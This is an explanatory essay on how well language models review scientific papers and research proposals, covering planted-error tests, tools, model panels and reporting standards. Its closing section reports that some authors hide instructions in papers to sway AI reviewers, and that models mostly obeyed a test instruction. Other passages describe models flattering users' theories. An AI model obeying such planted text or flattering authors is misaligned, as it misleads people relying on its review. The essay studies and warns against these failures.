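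Alharbi used this prompt only on papers with planted errors, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The rise in detection from 12.1% to 22.2% is a change of about 0.4 in z, and a rise in false alarms from 5% to 11% would have cancelled the gain in d′. This comparison is rough because the review had to give the location and nature of the planted error, which a model can't do just by calling more papers flawed. But a model could find more of the planted errors by reporting more of its doubtful suspicions, and some of those additional reports would be wrong.

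Both tests also favour detailed instructions because the instructions matched the planted errors. Alharbi's extra sentence named comparisons that would expose many of them. The long prompt used by Zubeldia and colleagues came from their review system, which has a separate part for each of the four types of error they planted. Someone reviewing a real paper doesn't know which errors to expect, and a checklist could draw attention away from anything it leaves out.

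Instructions might therefore help less with faulty reasoning, because it is harder to say in advance what to look for. A prompt could still include some general checks. For the sleep-app study, it could ask the model to find each causal claim, think of another explanation for the result, and state whether the study's design rules that explanation out. This is more specific than telling the model to be a sceptical referee, but neither of these tests shows whether it works.

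### An experiment that could settle it

The missing experiment is not complicated. It needs several current models, recent papers with planted errors, and clean copies of the same papers. The planted errors should include faulty inferences as well as wrong numbers, since a role might help with one and not the other. Each model would review every paper several times with each of four prompts:

1. The neutral prompt asks the model to report any error that undermines one of the paper's main claims.
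2. The institutional prompt makes the same request and adds that the model is refereeing for a leading journal.
3. The selectivity prompt makes the same request and adds that the model should assume the worst when in doubt, without mentioning a journal.
4. The checking prompt makes the same request and adds a list of specific checks.

Longer prompts can make models stricter, so all four prompts should be about equally long and detailed, with harmless background information added to the shorter ones. Comparing the second prompt with the third would then show whether the journal adds anything to a plain instruction to be strict.

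Each review should end with a rating from 0 to 100 of how likely the paper is to contain such an error, along with the error's location and an explanation. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) explains that a yes or no isn't enough because a judge can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving its threshold. Comparing two judges at their default settings therefore compares arbitrary points. With graded ratings, the experimenter can set the thresholds by the same rule for every prompt.

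For example, the experimenter could choose a cut-off for each prompt so that the model flags 10% of the clean copies. Suppose the neutral prompt then catches 40% of the flawed copies. If the institutional prompt also catches 40%, the framing has changed only the model's severity. If it catches 55%, the framing has improved the model's judgement. A catch should count only if the review identifies the planted error. Experts should also check the objections to the clean copies, without knowing which prompt produced them, because some of those papers will contain real errors.

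With yes-or-no verdicts, the experiment would need about 1,600 flawed and 1,600 sound papers to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 in d′ between two prompts, if the two sets of verdicts were independent. Using the same papers for every prompt would reduce that number, as would using the graded ratings, but a test on 30 papers could detect only a very large effect.

Half of the reviews should also begin with a statement that the user wrote the paper. If the framing works by removing the model's tendency to please the author, it should help mainly in those reviews. If it works by getting the model to review as a good referee would, it should help about equally in both halves.

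## Do tools and panels of models help?

A model told what to check may still be unable to do the check. It may lack access to a cited source or make a mistake in a long calculation. Users can give the model tools, such as a program that does the arithmetic, or ask several models and combine their answers.

### What a tool adds

Zubeldia and colleagues' review system, Skepthical, uses tools to check numbers, equations and citations. The example below applies the system's steps to three invented claims.

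Suppose a paper on water filters says that "the filter removed all detectable lead from 84 of 120 samples (75%)". Two models from different companies each record the numerical claims they find, along with the surrounding words and the type of calculation needed. The system keeps a claim only if the two records match. Another model then reads only the quoted passage and reports the number printed there, which guards against a misread or invented figure. Finally, a fixed Python program, rather than a language model, divides 84 by 120, gets 70% and flags the 75%.

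Suppose the paper simplifies (*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)² to 2*ab*. One model turns the equation into code, and a model from another company checks that the code matches the paper. A computer algebra program, which manipulates symbols by exact rules, works out that the left side is 4*ab*. It also tries ten random sets of values. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the left side is 12 and the right side is 6. These checks catch faulty steps, but if the paper miscopies a textbook formula and derives everything correctly from it, every step passes. Skepthical also has a model compare such formulas with their standard form, but that check depends on what the model knows.

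The paper might also claim that an earlier study found the filter lasts five years, when the study found this only in cold water. To check such citations, one model picks out the most important statements that rely on a citation, and the system downloads the cited papers from a preprint server. Another model is told to use only the statement and the cited paper, and picks one of five verdicts, including "supported", "partially supported", "contradicted" and "unrelated". Here "partially supported" would be right, because the paper left out the cold-water condition. In this case the tool only supplies the evidence, and a language model still makes the judgement.

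### The same instructions with and without tools

Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same long instructions to three systems. The first was a single call to Claude Opus 4.7. The second, Claude Code, used the same model but could run programs and download papers. The third, Skepthical, had to carry out the checks described above. The table gives the percentage of planted errors each system found and its false-flag share on the clean copies, for astrophysics followed by machine learning.

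| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False-flag share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53.3 / 72.2 | 5.2 / 11.5 |
| Claude Code, optional tools | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61.0 / 73.3 | 3.5 / 6.8 |
| Skepthical, enforced checks | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 70.6 / 76.7 | 2.8 / 4.0 |

In astrophysics, optional tools raised detection from 53.3% to 61.0%, and the gain came from numbers and mathematics, which a script can check. Enforced checks raised it further, to 70.6%. In machine learning, neither optional tools nor enforced checks made a significant difference. The machine learning papers contained less for the tools to check, with a median of 5 displayed equations compared with 12 in astrophysics.

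Access to tools did not help without instructions to use them. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code found a smaller share of errors than a single call to the same model, by about 8 percentage points in astrophysics and 9 in machine learning.

Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, even with the long instructions. Skepthical always tried to, and in astrophysics it found 20 percentage points more of the citation errors than Claude Code did. In machine learning it found slightly fewer, though that difference could be due to chance. Reading the cited papers probably added little there because the models had already learned more of that literature in training. Downloading cited papers is probably most useful when reviewing papers in small or new fields.

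Skepthical's tools account for less of its success than its design suggests. Of the 36 numerical errors it found in astrophysics, the numerical check identified 27. The citation check identified 11 of 21 citation errors, and the mathematics check only 7 of 31 mathematical errors. Models that read the paper as a whole caught most of the mathematical errors. When the numerical and citation checks missed an error, it was usually because no model had selected the claim for checking. This breakdown is approximate, because Claude produced it in a single pass.

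Skepthical's largest gain over Claude Code in astrophysics was on general errors, such as contradictions between sections, which it looks for without using its tools. To find these errors, models from Anthropic and Google write separate reports, an OpenAI model merges them, and another OpenAI model reads the paper independently. Claude Code used only Anthropic's model. The rise from 61.0% to 70.6% therefore mixes the effects of enforced checks and of combining models from three companies, and Zubeldia and colleagues ran no test that separates the two.

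GPT-5.5, with the concise version of the long prompt and no tools, found nearly as many errors as Skepthical. The gap was within two points in each field and could be chance. But on clean papers, 17% of GPT-5.5's objections in astrophysics and 21% in machine learning were wrong, compared with 3% and 4% of Skepthical's. Enforced checks may do more to prevent wrong objections than to find extra errors, though Skepthical's own module judged the objections to mathematics. Skepthical also took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, while a single call with the long prompt took about two minutes and cost $0.55 on average.

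### How much more can a panel find?

If three reviewers each miss 40% of the errors in a paper, and their misses are independent, the panel misses 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the errors. If all three miss the same errors, the panel still misses 40%.

Real panels fall between these extremes. For two reviewers who miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

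where *r* is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 40%, both miss 16% when *r* is 0, about 23% when *r* is 0.3, and 40% when *r* is 1.

Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 in which errors the main reviewers of the astrophysics papers caught. For Skepthical and Claude Code with the long instructions, the correlation was 0.27. Together, these two would have found about 83% of the errors, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone.

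Larger panels show the same pattern. The table compares the shares of planted errors that the best member found, that the whole panel found, and that the panel would have found if its members' misses had been independent.

| Panel | Best member | Whole panel | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine model set-ups (Litvak) | 71% | 91% | More than 99.9% |
| Six models running OpenAIReview (Nguyen and colleagues) | 71.6% | 83.3% | 99.3% |

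Some errors, such as the deleted passages in Litvak's test, are probably hard for every model, so a shared miss doesn't prove that the models reason alike. Either way, someone relying on the panel won't learn of the error from it.

Neither test counted wrong objections, and a pooled review includes every member's mistakes. Litvak's nine set-ups produced 3,211 comments on the ten papers, counting duplicates. An author would have had to sort through about 320 comments per paper to find nine planted errors.

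### Do AI reviewers raise the same points?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared the criticisms that AI and human reviewers made of the same *Nature*-family papers. Two criticisms matched if they made the same point about the same part of the paper. For example, a criticism that Figure 2 lacks error bars doesn't match a criticism that its colours are hard to read. When the team paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another AI reviewer, about 21% of the pairs matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

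These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because shorter reviews produce a higher share of matching pairs. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and agree on two, 2 of the 16 pairs match (12.5%). If they make eight each and agree on four, they still agree on half of their points, but only 4 of the 64 pairs match (6.25%). The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human ones 8.8, so length could explain about a factor of two in the six- or sevenfold gap. The AI reviewers would still agree with each other about three times as much as the humans did.

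Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the human criticisms, compared with 27% for one. If the three had been independent, they would have raised about 61% (1 − 0.73³). The panel criticised 83% of the targets that the humans criticised, but often raised different objections to them. A model judged which criticisms matched, with a correction for its error rate based on pairs that people had labelled.

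Baumann and colleagues measured the similarity of whole reviews by using a model to convert each one into a list of numbers that reflects its content and wording. They then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is most similar. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when written by AI and 0.81 when written by humans. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, at 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.47 for humans.

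Stock phrases explain part of this. The phrase "how does the method handle", which could begin a question about almost any paper, appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. In the real ICLR 2026 reviews, the gap across papers was much smaller (0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest), perhaps because reviewers used many different models and prompts.

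Similar reviews aren't necessarily bad, since two good reviewers should both report a fatal error, and this measure doesn't distinguish shared insights from shared wording. The scores are more worrying, because the two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15. This suggests that much of what the models agreed on was something the human reviewers didn't see in the papers.

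### What is agreement between models worth?

A user might treat an objection as confirmed if three models all make it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much such agreement is worth. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel provides about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

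Stronger models can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of eleven that included weaker models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

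It is unclear how much choosing models from different companies helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a test of labelling products for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between strong models from the same company and those from different companies.

All of these tasks have a limited set of answers, so two models can easily make the same mistake by chance. Two reviewers are much less likely to invent the same detailed objection to an equation. But if text-extraction software drops a square root, as happened with the checker that Bianchi and colleagues built, every model that receives the text may report the same nonexistent mistake. Giving one of the models the original PDF would make its agreement more informative.

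### Debate and mutual critique

Models can also criticise each other's objections before the user sees them. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind of debate on full papers with planted errors and on clean copies of them, but some 2026 studies come close.

Nguyen and colleagues tested coarse, an open system in which separate agents review each section, adversarial checks test the proofs in mathematical sections, and an editing step filters the comments. It found fewer planted errors than a single prompt with each of the four cheaper models they tried (12.8% versus 31.4% with Grok-4.1-Fast, for example). The filter may have removed good objections along with bad ones. The test measured only detection, not whether the surviving objections were more reliable.

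Other results suggest such a trade-off. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen, Niu and colleagues in which two debate methods mostly made models' reports more accurate but less complete. It also cites a 2026 test on finding mismatches between papers and their code. A team of agents without a filter found 75.0% of the mismatches, compared with 58.7% for a single agent, but the share of reports that were correct fell from 91.5% to 74.2%. Adding a filter restored that share.

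Liu's own experiment measured both detection and false alarms. It used 300 artificial credit memos, some with known inconsistencies, and checked each against six requirements. Either a single agent checked all six, or three agents checked two each without discussing them. Liu also ran the single agent three times and combined its answers. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Set-up | Defects found | False alarms on sound items |
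|---|---|---|
| One agent | 82.5% | 1.3% |
| Team of three | 87.7% | 2.5% |
| One agent run three times, any flag counts | 92.9% | 2.9% |
| One agent run three times, at least two flags needed | 84.3% | 0.3% |

The team found more defects than one agent but raised almost twice as many false alarms. Running the single agent three times and counting everything flagged in any run found still more defects, with about as many false alarms as the team. A short memo is much easier to check than a paper, but the comparison shows why panels should be tested against repeated runs of one model, not just a single run. Repeated runs don't always help, though. When Litvak ran models three times on the same psychology papers, the extra runs found no new errors.

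The repeat should also start in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had a model look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. It measured F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the session that had produced the work scored 21.7%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh one, so the clearest finding is that a second review in the same session does worse than a review in a new one.

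## Can models judge proposals and theories with no answer key?

Testing a reviewer, whether one model or a panel, requires knowing the right answers, which planted errors and retracted papers provide. New theories and research proposals usually have no such answers to check against, and they can be worthless even if they contain no false statements.

Suppose researchers propose to survey 500 office workers on whether they like daylight. The budget adds up, the sample is large enough and the cited studies exist. A reviewer who checked every sentence would find no error, but ten earlier surveys covered the same question and no decision depends on the answer. Or suppose someone proposes a theory that minds arise wherever "information folds back on itself". Nobody can show that this is false, because nobody can say what would count as folding. A tester could not list either fault as an error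 on a particular line.

Some researchers have looked for substitutes for the missing answers. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) used the rate at which a paper gathers citations. The models of the time predicted it badly, but the team also suspected that citations are a poor measure of a project's quality. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and used the reviewers' soundness scores as the answers. The set is large, but the reviewers had scored finished papers, including the results, and conference reviewers often disagree. The remaining option is to ask experts about the proposals themselves.

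### Choosing between two proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as why defences against malicious instructions do well in tests but fail against new attacks in use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it from 1 to 5 on their own, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal.

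At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared the preference only 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and then marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of 166. That left the 92 pairs, which involve only 50 proposals.

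Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with these labels 77% of the time, which gives an estimate of how well an expert would do. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

The 77% agreement rate covers only pairs on which somebody had a strong opinion, so it overstates how well experts agree about proposals in general. The experts had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone. Nobody carried out the projects to see which turned out better, so the figure measures only agreement. If a true ranking exists and each researcher matches it 87% of the time, with independent mistakes, two researchers will agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). In that case, even a judge that always matched the true ranking would match only 87% of the labels.

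Careful reading would have settled only some of the disagreements. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal and 9% because one did not know of earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. A model that disagrees with an expert on these matters has not necessarily made a mistake.

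### How much can 92 pairs show?

If a judge is right on a share *p* of *n* independent pairs, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Fable 5's standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 50% to 70%. The table uses the same formula for the other figures.

| Judge | Pairs | Agreement with the labels | 95% interval |
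|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all pairs | 92 | 60% | 50–70% |
| Fable 5, proposals answering different questions | 74 | 69% | 58–80% |
| Researchers, main estimate | 85 | 77% | 68–86% |
| Researchers, where one person had scored both proposals | 50 | 83% | 73–93% |
| Guessing | 92 | 50% | 40–60% |

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but its margin of about 13 points means it could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The true margins are wider because the same proposals recur in several pairs. If the 92 pairs carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the margin on Fable 5's score would be 14 points instead of 10.

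Fable 5's score is hard to distinguish from luck. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. The models' answers were probably correlated, which would make a score that high less likely by chance. Fable 5 also improved when it had more time to reason, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. These gains are some evidence of skill, but they all come from the same few proposals.

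Newer models do not seem to do better. In the original test, Claude Opus 5 scored near chance although it came out after Fable 5. In a rerun in November 2026, Sarah Wang found two newer models near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, below it. With 92 pairs, guessing is an unlikely explanation for a low score only if the score is about 40% or less. General ability does not seem to help much either. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance in the original test. Hong at Epoch AI similarly found that no model met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities.

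#### What misled the models

Part of the trouble came from the question printed above the proposals. The instructions told both researchers and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did. Judging by their written explanations, this seemed to drive 42% of the models' verdicts when both proposals answered the same question, and 5% when the questions differed.

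The effect on Fable 5 may have been large. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions and 60% of all 92, so it got only about four of the other 18 right, where random guessing would average nine. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. People usually tell a model what a proposal is for, so outside the test, too, a model may rate a poor plan highly because it addresses that purpose.

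Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the probability a model assigned to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. Anyone who asks a model to choose between two plans can run the comparison in both orders and disregard the preference if it changes.

Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested they often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked, which isn't the same as learning to judge a proposal.

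### A check for people who think they have made a breakthrough

Other users have a single theory and no rival to compare it with. Many have developed it over a long conversation with a model that kept describing it as important. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a quick test for these users. The post describes a typical reader who has published no peer-reviewed research in the area and has combined several fields, often with newly invented terms.

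The user attaches a document describing the project and pastes in a set prompt. The prompt asks for a 200-word summary, then for answers to these questions:

- How scientifically valid is the project, and how novel?
- Is it science, art or something else?
- Is the mathematics correct throughout?
- Some people do interesting research with language models, and others have been fooled into thinking they do. Which is this?

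The model must maintain several hypotheses about the project, give each a probability, and finish with an email to the author. The prompt assigns no expert role, which probably matters little because such roles barely improve accuracy. It also omits the fact that the project is the user's own, to guard against sycophancy.

The post recommends asking a leading model that has never seen the project, ideally on a new account, with memory and personalisation switched off. If the answer is critical, the user will be tempted to show it to the first model, which may explain the criticism away. Asking the new model what would fix the problems is safer, though it may also start to flatter the user in a long discussion.

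Users should also decide how much weight to give the model's answer before they see it. Suppose someone gives a theory a 10% chance of being right and thinks the model is equally likely to approve or reject it. If approval would raise the estimate to 15%, rejection must lower it to 5%, because the laws of probability require the two possible new estimates to average 10%. A user who would raise the estimate after approval but not lower it after rejection is breaking this rule, and writing both numbers down first makes that harder to do.

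A theory that survives is still unproven. The next step in eggsyntax's post is to derive a specific prediction, register it publicly and run an experiment that could refute it, which in effect creates the missing answer key. One commenter objected that plenty of good science begins with observation or explains existing results, so it has no hypothesis to register. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that readers who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse.

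#### Three rejected posts

There is very little evidence that the prompt works. The author first tried it on one real case. When a reader suggested using posts that LessWrong's moderators had rejected, the author quickly picked three and quoted two models' verdicts on each.

GPT-5 rated the first post's scientific validity low but thought a toy model could be salvaged, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the post's mathematical foundation critically flawed. The second post was a plan to reach human-level AI by combining existing techniques. GPT-5 described it as measured, while Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the components but saw no reason why combining them would produce general intelligence. The third post was about consciousness. Claude rated its validity low to moderate, Gemini rated it low, and both considered the post closer to philosophy than to science. The author found these verdicts fairly reasonable,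 including the milder one on the second post, which was full of jargon but not obvious nonsense.

Even if all three count as successes, they are weak evidence of how often the prompt fails. A prompt that failed on 63% of weak projects would still get three in a row right about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). In both cases where the author had quoted Gemini, it gave the harsher of the two verdicts. But after trying the prompt on more projects, the author planned to stop recommending Gemini because it became sycophantic too readily even with this prompt.

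The trial also could not show how often the prompt rejects good work, because it included only posts that moderators had rejected. The prompt might push a model towards rejection, since it mentions people who have been fooled, which hints at the user's suspicion. A fair test would mix weak projects with early drafts of ideas that later held up, all of them too recent for the models to have seen the outcome.

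Wrongly rejecting a theory can hurt the person who proposed it. One reader recognised their own project in the post's list of warning signs and felt crushed and humiliated. The experts they had written to never replied, and the reader eventually decided to prepare the work for peer review as the only way to get a proper answer. It is not known whether the project was any good, but a correct theory from an outsider could easily attract the same warning.

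### Arguments, verdicts and importance

Some readers disagreed with the advice to decide in advance how much weight to give the model's answer. One argued that users should engage with the model's arguments, since a criticism may identify a real but fixable flaw, or may show only that the model misunderstood a complicated idea. The author replied that people who have been fooled have already had plenty of feedback on details but lack a judgement of the whole. Unless they commit beforehand to giving that judgement weight, the author argued, they will dismiss it if they dislike it.

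The better policy depends on whether the user can check the arguments. Recent models' individual criticisms are mostly correct, but their overall scores are often too generous and change with the prompt. An expert should therefore pay more attention to the objections than to the verdict. Someone who cannot tell whether an equation is right must rely mostly on the verdict, and needs to avoid reading it selectively. A user can do both by committing to how much weight the verdict will get, then working through the objections one by one.

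Another objection was that the prompt covers validity and novelty but not importance. A correct result can be new only because nobody else thought it worth pursuing. One commenter who reviews for conferences often sees such papers, and the review form has a box for them. The daylight survey is another example. A second commenter suggested asking which field considers the problem worth solving, who works on it and what each of those people would say. This commenter also advised having a model search for earlier work on the idea instead of asking it whether the idea is new, since models are quick to answer yes. The author considered importance too subjective for a quick test.

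Models seem worse at judging a study's importance than its method. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A user could therefore reasonably trust a model's objection to a proposed control group more than its opinion that the project is worth doing.

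### When a machine can check the answer

Models do far better when success can be clearly measured. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight open-ended AI research problems, each with a numerical score. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert with less than half the computing time (a 2.3-fold reduction, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37).

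*TasteVal* and *TASTE* both claim to measure "research taste", but their tasks are very different. In *TasteVal*, the problem is fixed, and the model learns from each experiment whether its last idea worked. A judge of proposals gets no such feedback and has to decide whether the problem is worth the effort. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly distinguishes tasks with an easily verified number, which people can delegate even to an AI they do not trust, from choosing which numbers are worth improving.

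*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with verifiable answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the literature and able to run programs, answered 98% correctly at under three dollars per problem. This is good evidence that a model can solve a well-posed physics problem, but not that it can recognise a worthwhile new theory.

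Formal proofs depend least on a reviewer's judgement, because a program can check whether each step is valid. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The author's confidence or persistence cannot affect the result. A rejected proof may only have a gap, so the theorem may still be true. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes the announcement of a Lean proof made with Claude.

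Lean also does not check that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, it would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is a perfect square, which is true only because no such numbers exist. A reviewer therefore still has to read the definitions and the theorem, but not the steps of the proof. This takes little work for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians have long agreed on what it states. For the theory that minds arise where information folds back on itself, the main dispute is over the definitions, and a valid proof would not settle whether they describe minds.

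## How should a model-written review be reported?

People who cite a model's review in support of a paper often report only that the model found no serious flaw, without saying how often it finds serious flaws when they exist. How much the review supports the paper depends on that rate.

### What a clean review is worth

In a hypothetical example, two models review the same 1,000 papers, 30% of which have a serious flaw. Each wrongly reports a serious flaw in 10% of the sound papers, but one detects 60% of the real flaws and the other detects 12%.

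| | Model that detects 60% | Model that detects 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers with a clean review | 120 of 300 | 264 of 300 |
| Sound papers with a clean review | 630 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean review | 120/750 = 16% | 264/894 = 29.5% |
| Chance of a flaw after a reported flaw | 180/250 = 72% | 36/106 = 34% |

A clean review from the better model nearly halves the 30% risk, while one from the weaker model lowers it only to 29.5%, so the user learns almost nothing. The two detection rates are close to those Zubeldia and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on astrophysics papers with the one-sentence prompt, though that study counted planted errors of every severity.

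The general rule, a form of Bayes' rule, is

odds of a flaw after a clean review = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

A clean review from the better model lowers the odds of a flaw from 30:70 to 12:63. If a model's detection and false-alarm rates are equal, the odds don't change, however long and severe the reviews are. A low false-alarm rate can't make up for poor detection. Even if the weaker model never raised a false alarm, its clean review would leave a 27% chance of a flaw.

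The rule requires the false-alarm rate, but many evaluations publish only the false-flag share. Suppose a model makes ten objections to each sound paper. Of these objections, 95% are correct points about details and 5% wrongly allege a serious flaw. If the wrong ones occur at random, about 40% of the sound papers get at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Someone who uses 5% in the rule instead of 40% will conclude that a paper has an 84% chance of a serious flaw when the model reports one, but the correct figure is 39%.

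Readers will also disagree about the 30%, but if the report gives the detection and false-alarm rates, each reader can use their own estimate instead.

### What to include

Guidelines for research that uses language models already call for some of the items below. The others follow from the ways reviews go wrong.

1. The model, its exact version, any settings that affect the output, and the date. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) makes all of these mandatory. A product name isn't enough, because, as Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, acknowledge, a label such as "GPT-4" can cover versions that behave differently.
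2. The full prompt, including any role. The prompt can change how many errors a model finds, how severe it is, or both. Researchers often leave it out. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies, of which none gave its prompts in full and three gave nothing about them.
3. What the model received and which tools it used. The report should say whether the model had the PDF or extracted text, and whether it had the appendix, data and code. It should list the tools the model actually used, since a model may ignore a tool it has.
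4. Anything earlier in the conversation, such as a statement that the user wrote the paper or an argument about a previous review. If the session was new, the report can simply say so.
5. The number of runs, the number of versions of the paper that the model reviewed, and how the author chose the review they quote.
6. The complete output. Companies retire old versions of their models, so a reader may be unable to repeat the review.
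7. Which objections a person checked, who that person was, and what they concluded.
8. How the same set-up performed on planted errors and on clean copies.

The third item is easy to overlook. According to Zubeldia and colleagues, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer reads only the first 15 pages of a PDF. If it reports no errors, that is no evidence that a proof on page 20 is correct, but a reader told only that "an AI reviewer" checked the paper can't know that the proof wasn't read.

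The file may also contain text that people can't see. Baumann and colleagues note that some scientists hide instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from models. When the ICML conference organisers tested a harmless hidden instruction shortly before their 2026 submission deadline, most models obeyed it more than 80% of the time. Models may be more likely to resist an instruction to praise a paper, but anyone who reviews a stranger's PDF should search it for hidden text and report that they did.

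#### Several runs, one quotation

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it chooses its words partly at random, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out for research in radiology. An author can therefore run a review several times and quote the most favorable result.

Suppose an author runs the better model three times, independently, on one of the invented papers. If all three reviews are clean, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 30% to about 4%. But if the author planned to quote a clean review as long as at least one of the three was clean, the quoted review lowers the chance only to 25%. A reader can't tell these cases apart without knowing the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them. In practice, repeated runs tend to miss the same flaws, so both figures would be closer to the 16% for a single run.

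Revising the paper until the objections stop creates a similar problem. The revisions may have fixed real flaws, or they may only have removed the sentences that drew attention to them. The report should therefore list the objections to earlier versions and how the author dealt with each one.

#### A small test of the set-up

Few users can run a test with hundreds of planted errors, but many could plant ten errors in papers they know well and have the model review both the altered and original versions. They should report the results as counts, because percentages alone don't show how small the test was. If the model finds six of the ten errors, its true detection rate could be from about 31% to 83%. If it raises no false alarms on ten clean papers, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

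A published test of the same model can replace a new one if it used a similar prompt and similar papers. The match needs to be close, since the same model with the same prompt can find many more errors in one field than in another. Separate results for each type of error are more useful, because a model that catches most wrong numbers may miss most misused citations.

### The same review, reported badly and well

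Here is an invented example of a bad report:

> We asked a state-of-the-art AI model to review our proof adversarially, acting as a referee for a leading journal. It found no serious flaws.

A good report of the same review might read:

> On 12 October 2026 we gave Model X (version 3.1, default settings) the PDF of our 14-page paper, without the appendix. We have not revised the paper since. The model had no tools. We ran the prompt below three times, each time in a new session. In it, we told the model to act as a referee for a leading journal and to report any error that undermines a main theorem. In two runs, the model reported no serious flaw. In the third, it objected that Lemma 3 fails when *n* = 1. One of us checked the objection and thinks it is mistaken, because the lemma assumes that *n* is at least 2. Nobody has checked the nine minor objections. We attach all three reviews. With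 the same prompt and three runs per paper, the model identified the planted error in 12 of 20 altered papers and wrongly reported a serious flaw in 4 of 20 clean ones.

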